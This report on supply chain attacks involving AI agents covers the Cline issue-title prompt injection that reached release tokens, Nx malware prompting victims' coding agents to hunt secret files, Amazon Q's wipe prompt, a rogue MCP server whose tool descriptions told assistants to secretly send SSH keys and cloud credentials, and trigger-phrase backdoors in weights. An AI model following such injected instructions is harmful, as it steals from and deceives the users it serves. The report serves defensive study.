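# Software supply chain attacks that deliver AI agents, poisoned skills or tampered model weights

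## How packages, skills and model weights reach an organisation, and what vouches for them

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through something they install from a supplier they trust. The attacker corrupts a package, an update or a build system upstream, and the victim's machines then download the result as usual. These attacks predate today's AI, but organisations now also download AI agents, written instructions for agents (skills), and the files that hold trained models. They mostly get them from public download services called registries, such as npm for JavaScript packages, PyPI for Python packages, ClawHub for agent skills and Hugging Face for models.

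### From source code to a developer's machine

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library that parses dates. She keeps the source code in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub, where other maintainers may review her changes. When a new version is ready, an automated build pipeline, usually running on a hosted service, fetches the source, downloads the other packages the build needs and runs the tests. It then turns the project into a release file and uploads it to npm. Some days later, a developer at a bank runs an install command. His package manager finds the library by name on npm and downloads it, along with every package it depends on, directly or indirectly.

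SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for grading how far users can trust a build and the records about it. Its list of threats follows this same path, and the developer at the bank relies on somebody at every step.

| Step | Whom the user relies on | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and review | The author and the other maintainers | An insider, or someone with a stolen account, adds harmful code |
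| Source hosting | The operator of the repository | An intruder changes the code on the server |
| Build | The operator of the pipeline and everyone who can influence it | Something enters the release that was never in the source |
| Publishing | Everyone who holds a credential for the package's name | Someone uploads a file that the pipeline never made |
| Download | The registry and any mirror of it | The server hands out a different file |
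| Selection | The user's own care | The user installs a package with a similar name |

SLSA covers these rows unevenly. It does not address malicious producers, and it helps only indirectly against lookalike names. A package's SLSA level does not extend to its dependencies, each of which has its own authors, pipeline and credentials.

In SLSA's model, a registry maps a fixed name to a file that never changes, and publishing a new version points the name at a new file. Users trust the name, so an attacker who gains the right to publish under a well-known name can deliver their own file to everyone who asks for the newest version, without touching the source repository.

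### Install scripts and automatic updates

An install script is code that runs automatically when someone installs a package. Some packages have good reason to include one, for instance to compile a component for the user's machine. But npm long ran these scripts for indirect dependencies too, so one bad package deep in the tree could run an attacker's code before anyone had used the library. GitHub, which owns npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). Attackers like these scripts because they act quickly. GitHub explains in a review of its recent changes that a script can steal credentials immediately, without waiting for a program to run the package.

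Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, turned off dependencies' install scripts by default, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Developers now have to approve the scripts they want to run, and npm records the approvals in a file stored with the project. The package itself is still installed, so any malicious code outside its install scripts can run as soon as a program loads it.

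Automatic updates help attackers for a similar reason. Many projects accept any newer version of a dependency within some range, and many desktop tools and editor extensions update themselves without the user's approval. Malicious versions can therefore arrive the same way as security fixes. The damage depends heavily on the exposure window, which is the time between when a malicious version is published and when it is removed or deprecated. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. The delay helps only if somebody else scans or installs the release in the meantime and notices the problem.

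### Who may publish

For years, pipelines usually published packages with a publish token, a stored credential that lets its holder release new versions of a package. A copy of the token sits in the pipeline's settings or on a maintainer's disk. According to npm's documentation, tokens leak into logs, they often carry broader permissions than the job requires, and a stolen one keeps working until somebody revokes it.

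Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored publishing token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and which pipeline file may release the package. When that pipeline runs, its host issues a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow. If these match the maintainer's settings, the registry returns a short-lived credential, which on PyPI expires within 15 minutes (PyPI, *Security model and considerations*). PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 (PyPI, *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'*, 2023), and npm made it generally available in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

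The method relies on trust in a pipeline instead of a secret. An attacker who can run code inside that pipeline at the right moment does not need a long-lived credential. PyPI warns that weaknesses in a registered workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise", and advises maintainers to guard the workflow as they would guard a token.

Staged publishing, which npm added in May 2026, restores human approval to automated releases. The pipeline can submit a version, but the public cannot download it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, the maintainer can approve a version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). That month npm also introduced tokens that can stage a release but cannot publish one directly (GitHub, *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*,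 2026). npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that skip the two-factor check in January 2027.

These safeguards are recent, and many are voluntary. In August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described staged and trusted publishing as opt-in and "unevenly adopted", so someone who installs a package cannot assume its maintainers use either.

### Four kinds of evidence about a file

A **hash** is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different string. A user can check that a downloaded file is unchanged by comparing its hash with one recorded earlier. If the recorded hash was computed from an attacker's version of the file, that version will pass the check.

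A **signature** is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. It shows whose key signed the file, which may not be who released it, since anyone who steals the key can also sign. Partly to address key theft, the public service Sigstore signs with short-lived keys tied to an identity and logs each signature.

A **provenance attestation** is a signed record of which source, pipeline and build service produced a file. npm creates one automatically for packages released through trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab, if both the repository and the package are public. The record does not show whether the build ran the code the producer intended, a limit that SLSA stresses.

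A build is **reproducible** if anyone using the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a byte-identical file, according to the standard definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*. When independent parties reproduce the published file, they show that nothing was added to it between source and release. Someone should investigate if their copies differ from it.

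None of this evidence shows that a program is harmless. A dishonest author can publish malware with a matching hash, a valid signature, accurate provenance and a perfectly reproducible build. Harmful contents have to be found through review and registry scanning, in which a registry checks uploads for signs of malicious behaviour.

### Agents, skills, MCP servers and model weights

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, with the user's permissions. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, it reads the project's files, edits one, runs the test, reads the output and decides what to try next.

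A skill gives an agent a new ability. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match a skill's description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them and runs the bundled scripts if needed.

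Skills spread much faster than any system for vetting them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, introduced them in October 2025. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that two community registries listed 98,380 skills by January 2026. The registries had gathered these largely by crawling public repositories, and neither vetted what it listed. According to Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, required no formal review, signature or declaration of what a skill would need to access.

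An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as document search or database queries, through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and SecurityWeek calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) allows a server to be a remote service or a process on the user's own machine. A local server is ordinary software and can be installed from npm or PyPI like any other package. Servers declare their tools' inputs and outputs, but Bhardwaj points out that they do not declare what capabilities they need. A tool described as a file search could also run arbitrary commands, and nothing in the protocol would reveal it.

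Model weights are the numbers, stored in files, that determine how a trained model behaves. A large model has billions of them. Hashes and signatures work on a weights file exactly as they do on a package, but nobody can review the file by reading the numbers to see what the model will do. Rebuilding the weights is also seldom practical when it means repeating an expensive training run.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text it was only meant to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does. Databases had a similar problem, which engineers fixed by keeping commands separate from data. David C doubts that the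 same fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in way to separate the developer's request from the applicant's CV.

### Three things an attacker could deliver

An attacker who controls one of these channels could use it to deliver an agent. A package or update could install a program that lets a language model choose its actions, or replace a component of an agent the victim already runs. The agent may be legitimate, well-known software, so a malware scanner would have no malicious file to find. It is still a problem because nobody at the organisation decided to install it and someone else may be able to direct it.

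The attacker could also deliver only instructions, as text in a skill, a package's documentation or any other file that an agent will read. This text can cause harm without any malicious program, but only on a machine with an agent. Scanners built for code handle it poorly. Liu and colleagues searched scripts for suspicious patterns in the usual way, but found that harmful instructions in free text varied too much in style and phrasing for pattern matching, so they added a language model to read the text.

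Altered weights change the model's behaviour. An attacker might modify a model so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Defenders have no script to block or sentence to flag, and the change may show only on inputs the attacker chose. Malicious code hidden in a model file is different because it is ordinary malware, which runs when a program loads the file.

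### What sets agents apart from ordinary software

Malware in an ordinary package also runs with the user's permissions, but people give agents wide access on purpose. A coding agent must be able to read the project, run commands and reach the network to be of much use, and it often works through accounts the developer is already logged in to. Liu and colleagues observe that installing a skill typically grants it the user's full local privileges with little scrutiny. The attacker can therefore skip finding and exploiting a flaw.

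Agents also treat text as instructions, so a README file, which is inert to an ordinary program, can lead an agent to do damage. So can a code comment or an error message. According to David C, the possible harm is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced outside the model. He also likes a rule of thumb from an online exchange that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Skills fit this rule badly because the user installs a skill so that the agent will follow a stranger's text with the user's privileges.

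Finally, an agent's wanted and unwanted actions can look alike to monitoring tools. Reading a stored key involves the same system call whether it is routine configuration or the first step of a theft. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers, with fake credentials as bait, and recorded network traffic, system calls and file access. Of these, 762 set off at least one alarm. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, so about four in five of the skills that set off an alarm were not confirmed. Each skill was tested for a minute at a time. Monitoring an agent at work on a developer's machine is considerably harder, because reading credentials and contacting outside servers may be part of its job.

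## Cline, February 2026: a coding tool's update that installed a second agent

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publish token to release a new version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a second agent that Cline's users had not asked for. The thief probably got the token through a third agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up to sort bug reports. Nobody has shown that OpenClaw did anything on the machines it reached.

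### An issue helper that strangers could steer

Developers use Cline as an extension to an editor such as VS Code or as a command-line program, the Cline CLI. Anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report, called an issue, on the project's public repository. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an automated job in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read each new issue and wrote a first response.

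The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw within days. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that anyone could start the job by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the model's instructions, and the model had tools that could run arbitrary commands, so a prompt injection in the title could make the helper run a stranger's code. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude complied in every attempt.

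Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January, through GitHub's reporting form and by email. He then wrote to a Cline developer, the chief executive and the security address again, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. By then, strangers had been able to steer the helper for 50 days, including 39 after Khan's report. Cline later told him that its response time had been "unacceptable".

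Somebody else had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue dated from 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. Its title closely resembled those Khan had written for his tests in a repository that was public at the time, and Bargury thinks the other person found them there. Khan denies having tested on Cline's own repository, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Aikido Security had also publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration before then.

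### From the helper to the release credentials

The helper had few permissions. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the repository and write to issues, and it held none of the credentials for publishing Cline. But it ran in the same automation system as the nightly release job, which built test versions of Cline and did hold those credentials. The two jobs shared some stored files, and the release job used them without checking them. Anyone who controlled the helper could therefore tamper with a file that the release job would later use, and so run their own code in the job that held the credentials.

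The credentials for nightly releases could also publish production releases. The two extension marketplaces tied their tokens to a publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could release the main one. npm tied its token to a package, and Cline published nightly and production versions of the CLI under one package name. Cline told Khan that its production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But that approval applied only to the release pipeline, and anyone with the npm token could bypass the pipeline and upload a version directly.

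The evidence that someone took this route is circumstantial but fairly good. Bargury found that the suspicious account had opened a series of test issues between 28 and 31 January. Khan saw unexplained failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind produced by a testing tool he had written. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* still treats the exact method of the theft as unconfirmed.

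None of the individual techniques was new, as Khan points out, but the helper made it easier for outsiders to run code in a project's pipeline. They had previously needed to submit code, compromise a maintainer or find a more conventional flaw in the pipeline, and here they only had to write an issue title. David C's rule of thumb about privileges would have excluded this arrangement, because a stranger's issue title would never have come with the right to run commands. Khan similarly advised Cline to limit the helper to reading files and a few necessary GitHub functions, to keep shared files out of release jobs, and to publish nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials. All of these measures would work even if the model followed every injected instruction.

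### The wrong token

On 9 February, Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials. It replaced those for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear in that view.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. It had also audited all releases up to 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. The audit may well have been correct, but it could not cover later releases. One token still worked, and someone used it six days after Cline's reply.

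### Eight hours on npm

The times below come from Cline's advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), and from the security company StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The nightly version's time comes instead from its version number.

| 17 February (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the exposed token |
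| 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 12:17 | Cline's pipeline builds a nightly test version |
| 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 19:30 | Cline deprecates version 2.3.0 |

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program file as version 2.2.3, byte for byte. The only change was an added script that ran on install and installed the newest version of OpenClaw from npm for use anywhere on the machine. The update did not affect the editor extensions. Cline revoked the right token the same day.

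StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, but some headlines reported the figure as 4,000 compromised machines. It looks like ordinary traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or roughly 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker did not have to lure anybody, because the usual installs and updates were enough.

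Some of those downloads led to installations. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), which gave no figure.

The release came out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. StepSecurity flagged it after 14 minutes, but it stayed up for almost eight hours. Fast detection by an outside company mainly helps organisations that act on its alerts or wait before accepting new versions. Likhith describes one project whose automatic check kept the bad release out because, by default, it rejects npm versions less than two days old.

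### Whether OpenClaw started by itself

Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to deliver because it can use the terminal, read the whole disk, and run a background service that accepts commands and survives a restart. He says that installing OpenClaw sets up this service, which would give an attacker a foothold even after the user removed Cline. Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, says that the compromised release neither installed nor started the service. If Plate is right, victims had unused software on their disks rather than a running agent.

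Plate's account seems better supported. The added script only installed the package, and Plate addresses what that installation did. Likhith describes how OpenClaw is designed to work, but doesn't report any machine on which the service started after someone installed Cline 2.3.0.

A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) pointed out that OpenClaw cannot do anything until someone configures it with keys for a language model, and that an attacker who supplied their own keys would have left a clue to their identity. Likhith was also concerned about a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw that let outsiders take control of it, but the same reader noted that the script had fetched the newest version, where the flaw was already fixed.

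The companies also gave different cleanup advice. Plate wrote that users did not need to change their credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) told them to replace any that had been accessible on the machine. Nobody has reported any code in the release that read credentials, so Snyk's advice looks like a low-effort precaution for developers who cannot be sure what else ran.

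### What the registry data settle about provenance

Likhith writes that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases came through trusted publishing and carried provenance attestations, which would have made version 2.3.0 stand out at once. But Snyk says Cline moved to trusted publishing after the incident. Cline's advisory can be read as supporting Snyk's account, since it lists trusted publishing among the things the project "now" uses.

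Plate reproduces npm's records for two versions. An ordinary Cline account published version 2.3.0, which has no attestation. The nightly version in the table above has an attestation and lists GitHub's build service as its publisher. Trusted publishing was therefore already in use at 12:17, seven hours before Cline released its fix, so Snyk's order of events cannot be right, at least for the nightly versions.

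However, that nightly version came out 51 minutes after version 2.3.0, so it cannot show whether earlier releases had attestations. Presumably at least one did, though the evidence is only indirect. StepSecurity raised its alarm before the nightly version existed, and Likhith lists the break with trusted publishing among the anomalies that "immediately stood out".

"All" is harder to believe, because the nightly job held an npm token worth stealing in January, which suggests that it was publishing with one. Cline also told Khan that "authorized Cline org accounts" had published every npm version up to 9 February, which is an odd way to describe releases by GitHub's build service. Most likely, Cline had switched to trusted publishing not long before the attack, perhaps while cleaning up after Khan's disclosure. The record for version 2.2.3 would help to settle this, but Plate does not print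 it, and Likhith prints a trusted-publishing record without saying which version it belongs to.

Plate infers from the metadata that Cline left publishing by token enabled after the switch to trusted publishing, whenever that took place. npm recommends restricting token publishing once trusted publishing is set up, and if Cline had done so, the stolen token could not have been used to release anything. Anyone who checked could have seen that the attestation was missing, and someone who rebuilt the package from source would presumably have noticed the extra script too, but npm served the version anyway. Plate thinks developers can check attestations by hand only for the packages they install directly, and that for the hundreds or thousands of indirect ones, the package manager would have to refuse a version that has lost its attestation.

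npm has since reduced what a thief can do with some tokens. Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer create further tokens, add maintainers or change the trusted publishing settings. Publishing a release is not on that list. If Cline's token was of this kind, the same theft would probably still work until npm's planned end to direct publishing with such tokens.

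### Who published version 2.3.0

Bargury argues that the culprit was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for reward or reputation. The account that posted the 28 January issue had tried a different attack the day before, on a test repository that Bargury says the software company New Relic had set up to invite such attempts. The release contained nothing malicious. He concludes that the evidence is "consistent with a security research demonstration".

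The anonymous email of 10 February fits this reading, since a thief who planned to use a token quietly would have no reason to announce that it still worked. The attacker could have been a bug hunter who warned Cline, saw nothing change and decided to prove that the token worked.

Bargury reports high confidence that one person both stole the credentials and published the release. But his working notes from the day before, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list as an open question whether the release came from that person's account or from a third party who had obtained the tokens. His report offers little evidence to settle this, and the account no longer exists. Khan only presumes that whoever published the release had exploited the flaw he found. No public evidence ties the email's sender to either the theft or the release.

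A harmless payload is also consistent with other motives. LWN's readers suggested a joke, an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation numbers, and a stunt by someone selling security products. Who did it and why remain unknown. Even if Bargury is right, installing software on strangers' machines without asking them or Cline was well outside normal research practice.

### A harmless payload and a serious breach

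Cline rates the incident as low severity in its advisory and says on its website that "no malicious code was delivered". Plate agrees that the impact was low and writes that the attack has "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". Cline found no evidence that any user's data had been exposed.

Others classified the release as much more serious. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists it as malware, and Snyk's *cline@2.3.0* rates it critical, the highest level. Bargury objects to the low rating ("This is as high as it gets") despite thinking the payload was benign.

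These judgements measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. On the evidence so far, the low rating fairly describes what the release did to a machine, but it is a poor guide to what the attacker could have done. The install script ran with the full permissions of developers, who often have access to source code and cloud credentials. Those users escaped harm because the attacker chose a harmless payload, and no control at Cline or npm would have prevented a harmful one.

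The worst scenario in circulation needs trimming, though. Snyk warns that a more serious attacker could have pushed a backdoor through the editor extension, which has more than five million installs, many of which update automatically. That was a real possibility from around the end of January, if the thief had the marketplace tokens by then, until Cline replaced them. By 17 February, going by Cline's post-mortem, only the npm token still worked, and it covered only the CLI. (The anonymous emailer's claim to a working OpenVSX credential on 10 February sits awkwardly with this, but nobody has confirmed it.)

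A narrower question is whether the case proved that attackers can usefully deliver an agent. Snyk quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia on why they might want to: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Zacharia's point is that attackers who can send prompts to the installed agent remotely no longer need to write malware.

Cline's case supports the first half of this idea. The attacker used a stolen token to put a full-featured agent on an unknown number of machines, through an update that users had every reason to trust, and the package it installed was genuine. The case doesn't support the second half, because nobody has shown that the attacker could send OpenClaw a prompt, and without a running service or a model key the agent could not have acted on one. The delivery also didn't depend on the payload being an agent. The LWN reader asked why anyone who could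 run an install script would bother with OpenClaw, when an ordinary remote-access program would have done the job with less trouble. For this attack, the only good answer is that the attacker wanted to be noticed or amused.

### No confirmed successor

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which attackers compromised a trusted package and used it to install an agent that then worked for them, though a few incidents come close.

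The nearest case is a campaign that Elastic Security Labs described in October 2026. According to *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (Cornelißen, 2026), a fake start-up accelerator called Apex offered cryptocurrency companies free AI credits and a coding agent to install from npm. The agent was a copy of an existing one, Oh My Pi, with 12 of its 1,363 files changed. The altered copy sent every request meant for a language model to the attackers' server, including the user's prompts and the contents of any files that the agent read. In Elastic's test, a local file reached the server after the agent had read it once. This agent did work for the attackers while it appeared to work for its user. But the attackers had to persuade each victim to install it under a name they had invented, and they did not compromise any established supplier.

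Earlier, in May 2026, OSV's *Malicious code in @shadanai/openclaw (npm)* (2026) described a repackaged version of OpenClaw. Its install script opened the agent to other machines on the local network and turned off a check on which devices could connect. OSV withdrew the entry a week later, so it is weak evidence of an attack. Like Apex's agent, the package had its own name and did not arrive through somebody else's update.

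In August, *14 Trojanized npm Packages Drop RedC2 4.0 Linux Backdoor With AI-Assisted C2* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reported on working calendar utilities that installed what the article calls an AI-powered implant. The packages were malicious from the start. The AI in the headline refers to the system the attackers use to control infected machines, and the article describes the program on the victim's machine as a backdoor that takes orders from a remote server.

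Attackers who hijack trusted packages still have simpler options than installing an AI agent. In November 2026, intruders used compromised maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of bee-js, an established npm package, and a tampered release of a related desktop program. Both delivered a conventional backdoor, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026).

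## Nx, August 2025, and later worms: malicious packages that used agents already installed

The agent delivered to Cline's users was unconfigured and, as far as anyone has shown, did nothing. Many developers, however, already have a working agent on their machines, and any program running under the developer's account can start it and give it a task.

The main public case involved Nx, a build tool that developers install from npm. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions whose install script used the victim's own copy of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to look for files worth stealing. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first known case of its kind. The agents contributed little, and ordinary code in the same script did most of the stealing. Later attackers mostly used agents to keep restarting their malware.

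### How the malicious versions reached npm

Nx's public repository had an automated job that checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that anyone may propose. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account of the attack, the job could be made to run commands placed in a title. Cline's issue helper had a similar weakness months later, but the Nx job didn't involve a model. The Nx job held no publish token, but it had broad rights over the repository. The attacker used these rights to run an altered version of the release pipeline, which did hold the token, and copy the token out. The team had already removed the faulty job from its main branch, and Kurmi thinks the attacker found it on an old branch.

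The attacker used the token to publish the malicious versions directly to npm, which served them even though they had no provenance attestation. The same thing later happened at Cline. The Nx team learned from the missing attestation that the versions had come from outside its pipeline.

The first malicious version of the main package appeared at 22:32 UTC. Seven more followed within about two hours, along with several malicious versions of related packages. Strumpflohner says the versions were live for four hours, and Kurmi says just over five. Kurmi's timeline accounts for both figures, because npm removed the bad versions of the main package after four hours and 12 minutes, and Nx cut off the compromised account after five hours and 20 minutes. At 10:20 the next morning, npm was still removing malicious versions of related packages that the first reports had missed.

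Nx has about six million installs a week. Some victims had not knowingly installed anything that night. Nx Console, the project's editor extension, downloaded the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening an editor could be enough to run the malware.

On Mac and Linux machines, the install script collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys). It then started whichever of the three agents it found, with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them in plain English to list files that might be worth stealing. It uploaded everything it had collected to a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

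### What the attacker took

In the first of three stages, the malware exposed victims' secrets (tokens, keys and passwords). On 28 August, the attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed more secrets. On 31 August, the attacker used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. The fullest counts are in reports by two security companies, Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* and GitGuardian (2025).

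| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage: victims | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing secrets |
| First stage: distinct secrets | Over 2,000 verified | 2,349, about half still valid when checked |
| Second stage: accounts | At least 480, two thirds of them organisations | No count |
| Second stage: repositories made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Second stage: secrets inside them | Thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

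The two companies' counts roughly agree for the first stage but not for the second, and neither company explains the difference. Kurmi says the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised personal accounts, so the companies may have counted different things.

News reports often give a single total. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives totals of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories, which look like sums of Wiz's figures for the separate stages. The second stage used tokens from the first, so the account total probably counts some victims twice.

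GitHub took the first public repositories down within hours, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. Wiz also contacted over 50 large organisations whose secrets had leaked, and most of them had not known about it.

### How often the agents complied

The malware needed the victim to have a working agent, the agent to accept the task, and the answer to be useful. It failed on many machines at each step. GitGuardian found an agent or similar tool on a third of the affected machines, and Wiz found one on about half. Some of these tools could not run because the account had no credit, the login had expired or the user had never approved running without permission checks.

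Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Wiz saw similar behaviour in Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, and fewer refusals from Gemini. But Gemini's default settings confine it to the project folder, which stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

GitGuardian counted 366 machines on which the malware tried to use an agent, and 95 of them (26%) produced the requested list. Wiz says the agents led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. It seems to mean under a quarter of all victims, including those without an agent, since files leaked in 250 of the thousand or so cases it examined. If so, the success rate on machines that had an agent is considerably higher in Wiz's data than in GitGuardian's.

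The attacker rewrote the request twice in about two hours. One version claimed that the search was part of an authorised security test, and Wiz links that wording to more refusals. GitGuardian suggests that refusals may be an unintended but valuable security control. They protected some people, but they are not a dependable defence, because most requests to Claude did not end in refusal, many of the failures had technical causes, and the figures describe the models of August 2025.

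### Whether a plain script would have done as well

The Nx attacker largely did not need a language model to search a disk. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the agents' lists led to, against more than 2,000 secrets overall. This comparison somewhat understates the agents' usefulness, because the script had already taken the tokens from the obvious places. But the first request to the agents consisted largely of folders to search and file names to match, which a script could have handled on every machine, without refusals or expired logins.

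The attacker never used the agent for anything a simple script could not do. An agent could in principle open a meeting note and recognise a password in the text. In all three versions of the request, however, the attacker asked only for the locations of files, and in the later two told the agent to leave the contents alone.

Wiz suggests a better reason for using an agent, which is that the method is flexible and unfamiliar and might evade detection. A request in English contains no search code for a scanner to recognise. That may be an advantage, but there is little sign it helped here. A member of the public raised the alarm about two hours after the first release, and the rest of the script was conventional malware that any scanner could have examined.

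Attackers have also stolen far more without this technique. In late 2025, the second wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads itself to new victims), exposed 33,185 distinct secrets, of which 3,760 were still valid when GitGuardian checked them, according to SC Media. Snyk's *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* (2026) describes that wave as stealing npm tokens and using them to republish infected packages, and mentions no agents. The wave hit over 600 packages, so it was likely to steal more whatever method it used.

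### Amazon Q, July 2025: hostile instructions in an official release

A few weeks before the Nx attack, someone tried to use victims' own AI agents against them. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that on 13 July 2025, a person using the name lkmanka58 added malicious code to the public repository of Amazon Q's VS Code extension. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code started Amazon's agent and prompted it to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources.

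According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the company's build configuration had broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used that token to commit the code, and Amazon's next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it. A syntax error prevented the code from running, and Amazon says no customer's systems changed. The company replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean one.

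The agent let the attacker write a destructive program as a short request, which Amazon's own product would then carry out. The objection that a plain script could do the same job is even stronger here, because deleting files takes very little code. But the attacker may not have cared about that. He said he wanted to expose "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider (2025), and using the agent suited that purpose.

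The Nx versions bypassed the project's pipeline, but the code in version 1.84.0 went through the normal one, so neither an attestation nor a rebuild from source would have shown anything wrong.

### SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026: a rogue tool server

The SANDWORM_MODE worm, which Socket disclosed in February 2026, tried to give agents standing instructions, whereas Nx's malware gave them a single task. The worm spread through 19 malicious npm packages, according to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026). Several had names one typo away from those of popular packages, including Claude Code's.

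Raj (2026) analyzed the worm's code in *SANDWORM_MODE*. The worm first used ordinary code to collect npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables, cryptocurrency keys and password manager entries. On developers' machines, it then waited at least two days, longer than most automated tests run. After that, it installed a rogue MCP server and added it to the settings of any coding assistants it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf.

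An assistant learns how to use each tool by reading its description. The rogue server's descriptions contained a prompt injection telling the assistant to gather SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and cloud credentials and pass them to the server without telling the user. The user would see a working tool and never read the description.

The settings stay in place after the user removes the package, so the assistant could keep collecting new credentials for months, which Nx's malware could not do. The collection would also look like the assistant's normal work. CrowdStrike tried to write detection rules for 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were reliable enough to alert customers.

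Sources disagree on whether the rogue server ever got credentials to the attackers. CrowdStrike writes that it had assistants send credentials out, and SC Media reports that the credentials left with the rest of the stolen data. Raj found that the server only saved them in a hidden folder, and he could find no code that later collected them. His account is more specific and probably the better guide to the samples he examined. It also fits Socket's view, reported by SC Media, that the attackers were still testing the worm. None of these sources reports how many victims' assistants followed the server's instructions.

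Raj says Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication because they contained a large block of disguised code that decoded and ran itself.

### Mini Shai-Hulud, April 2026: malware that ran at each session

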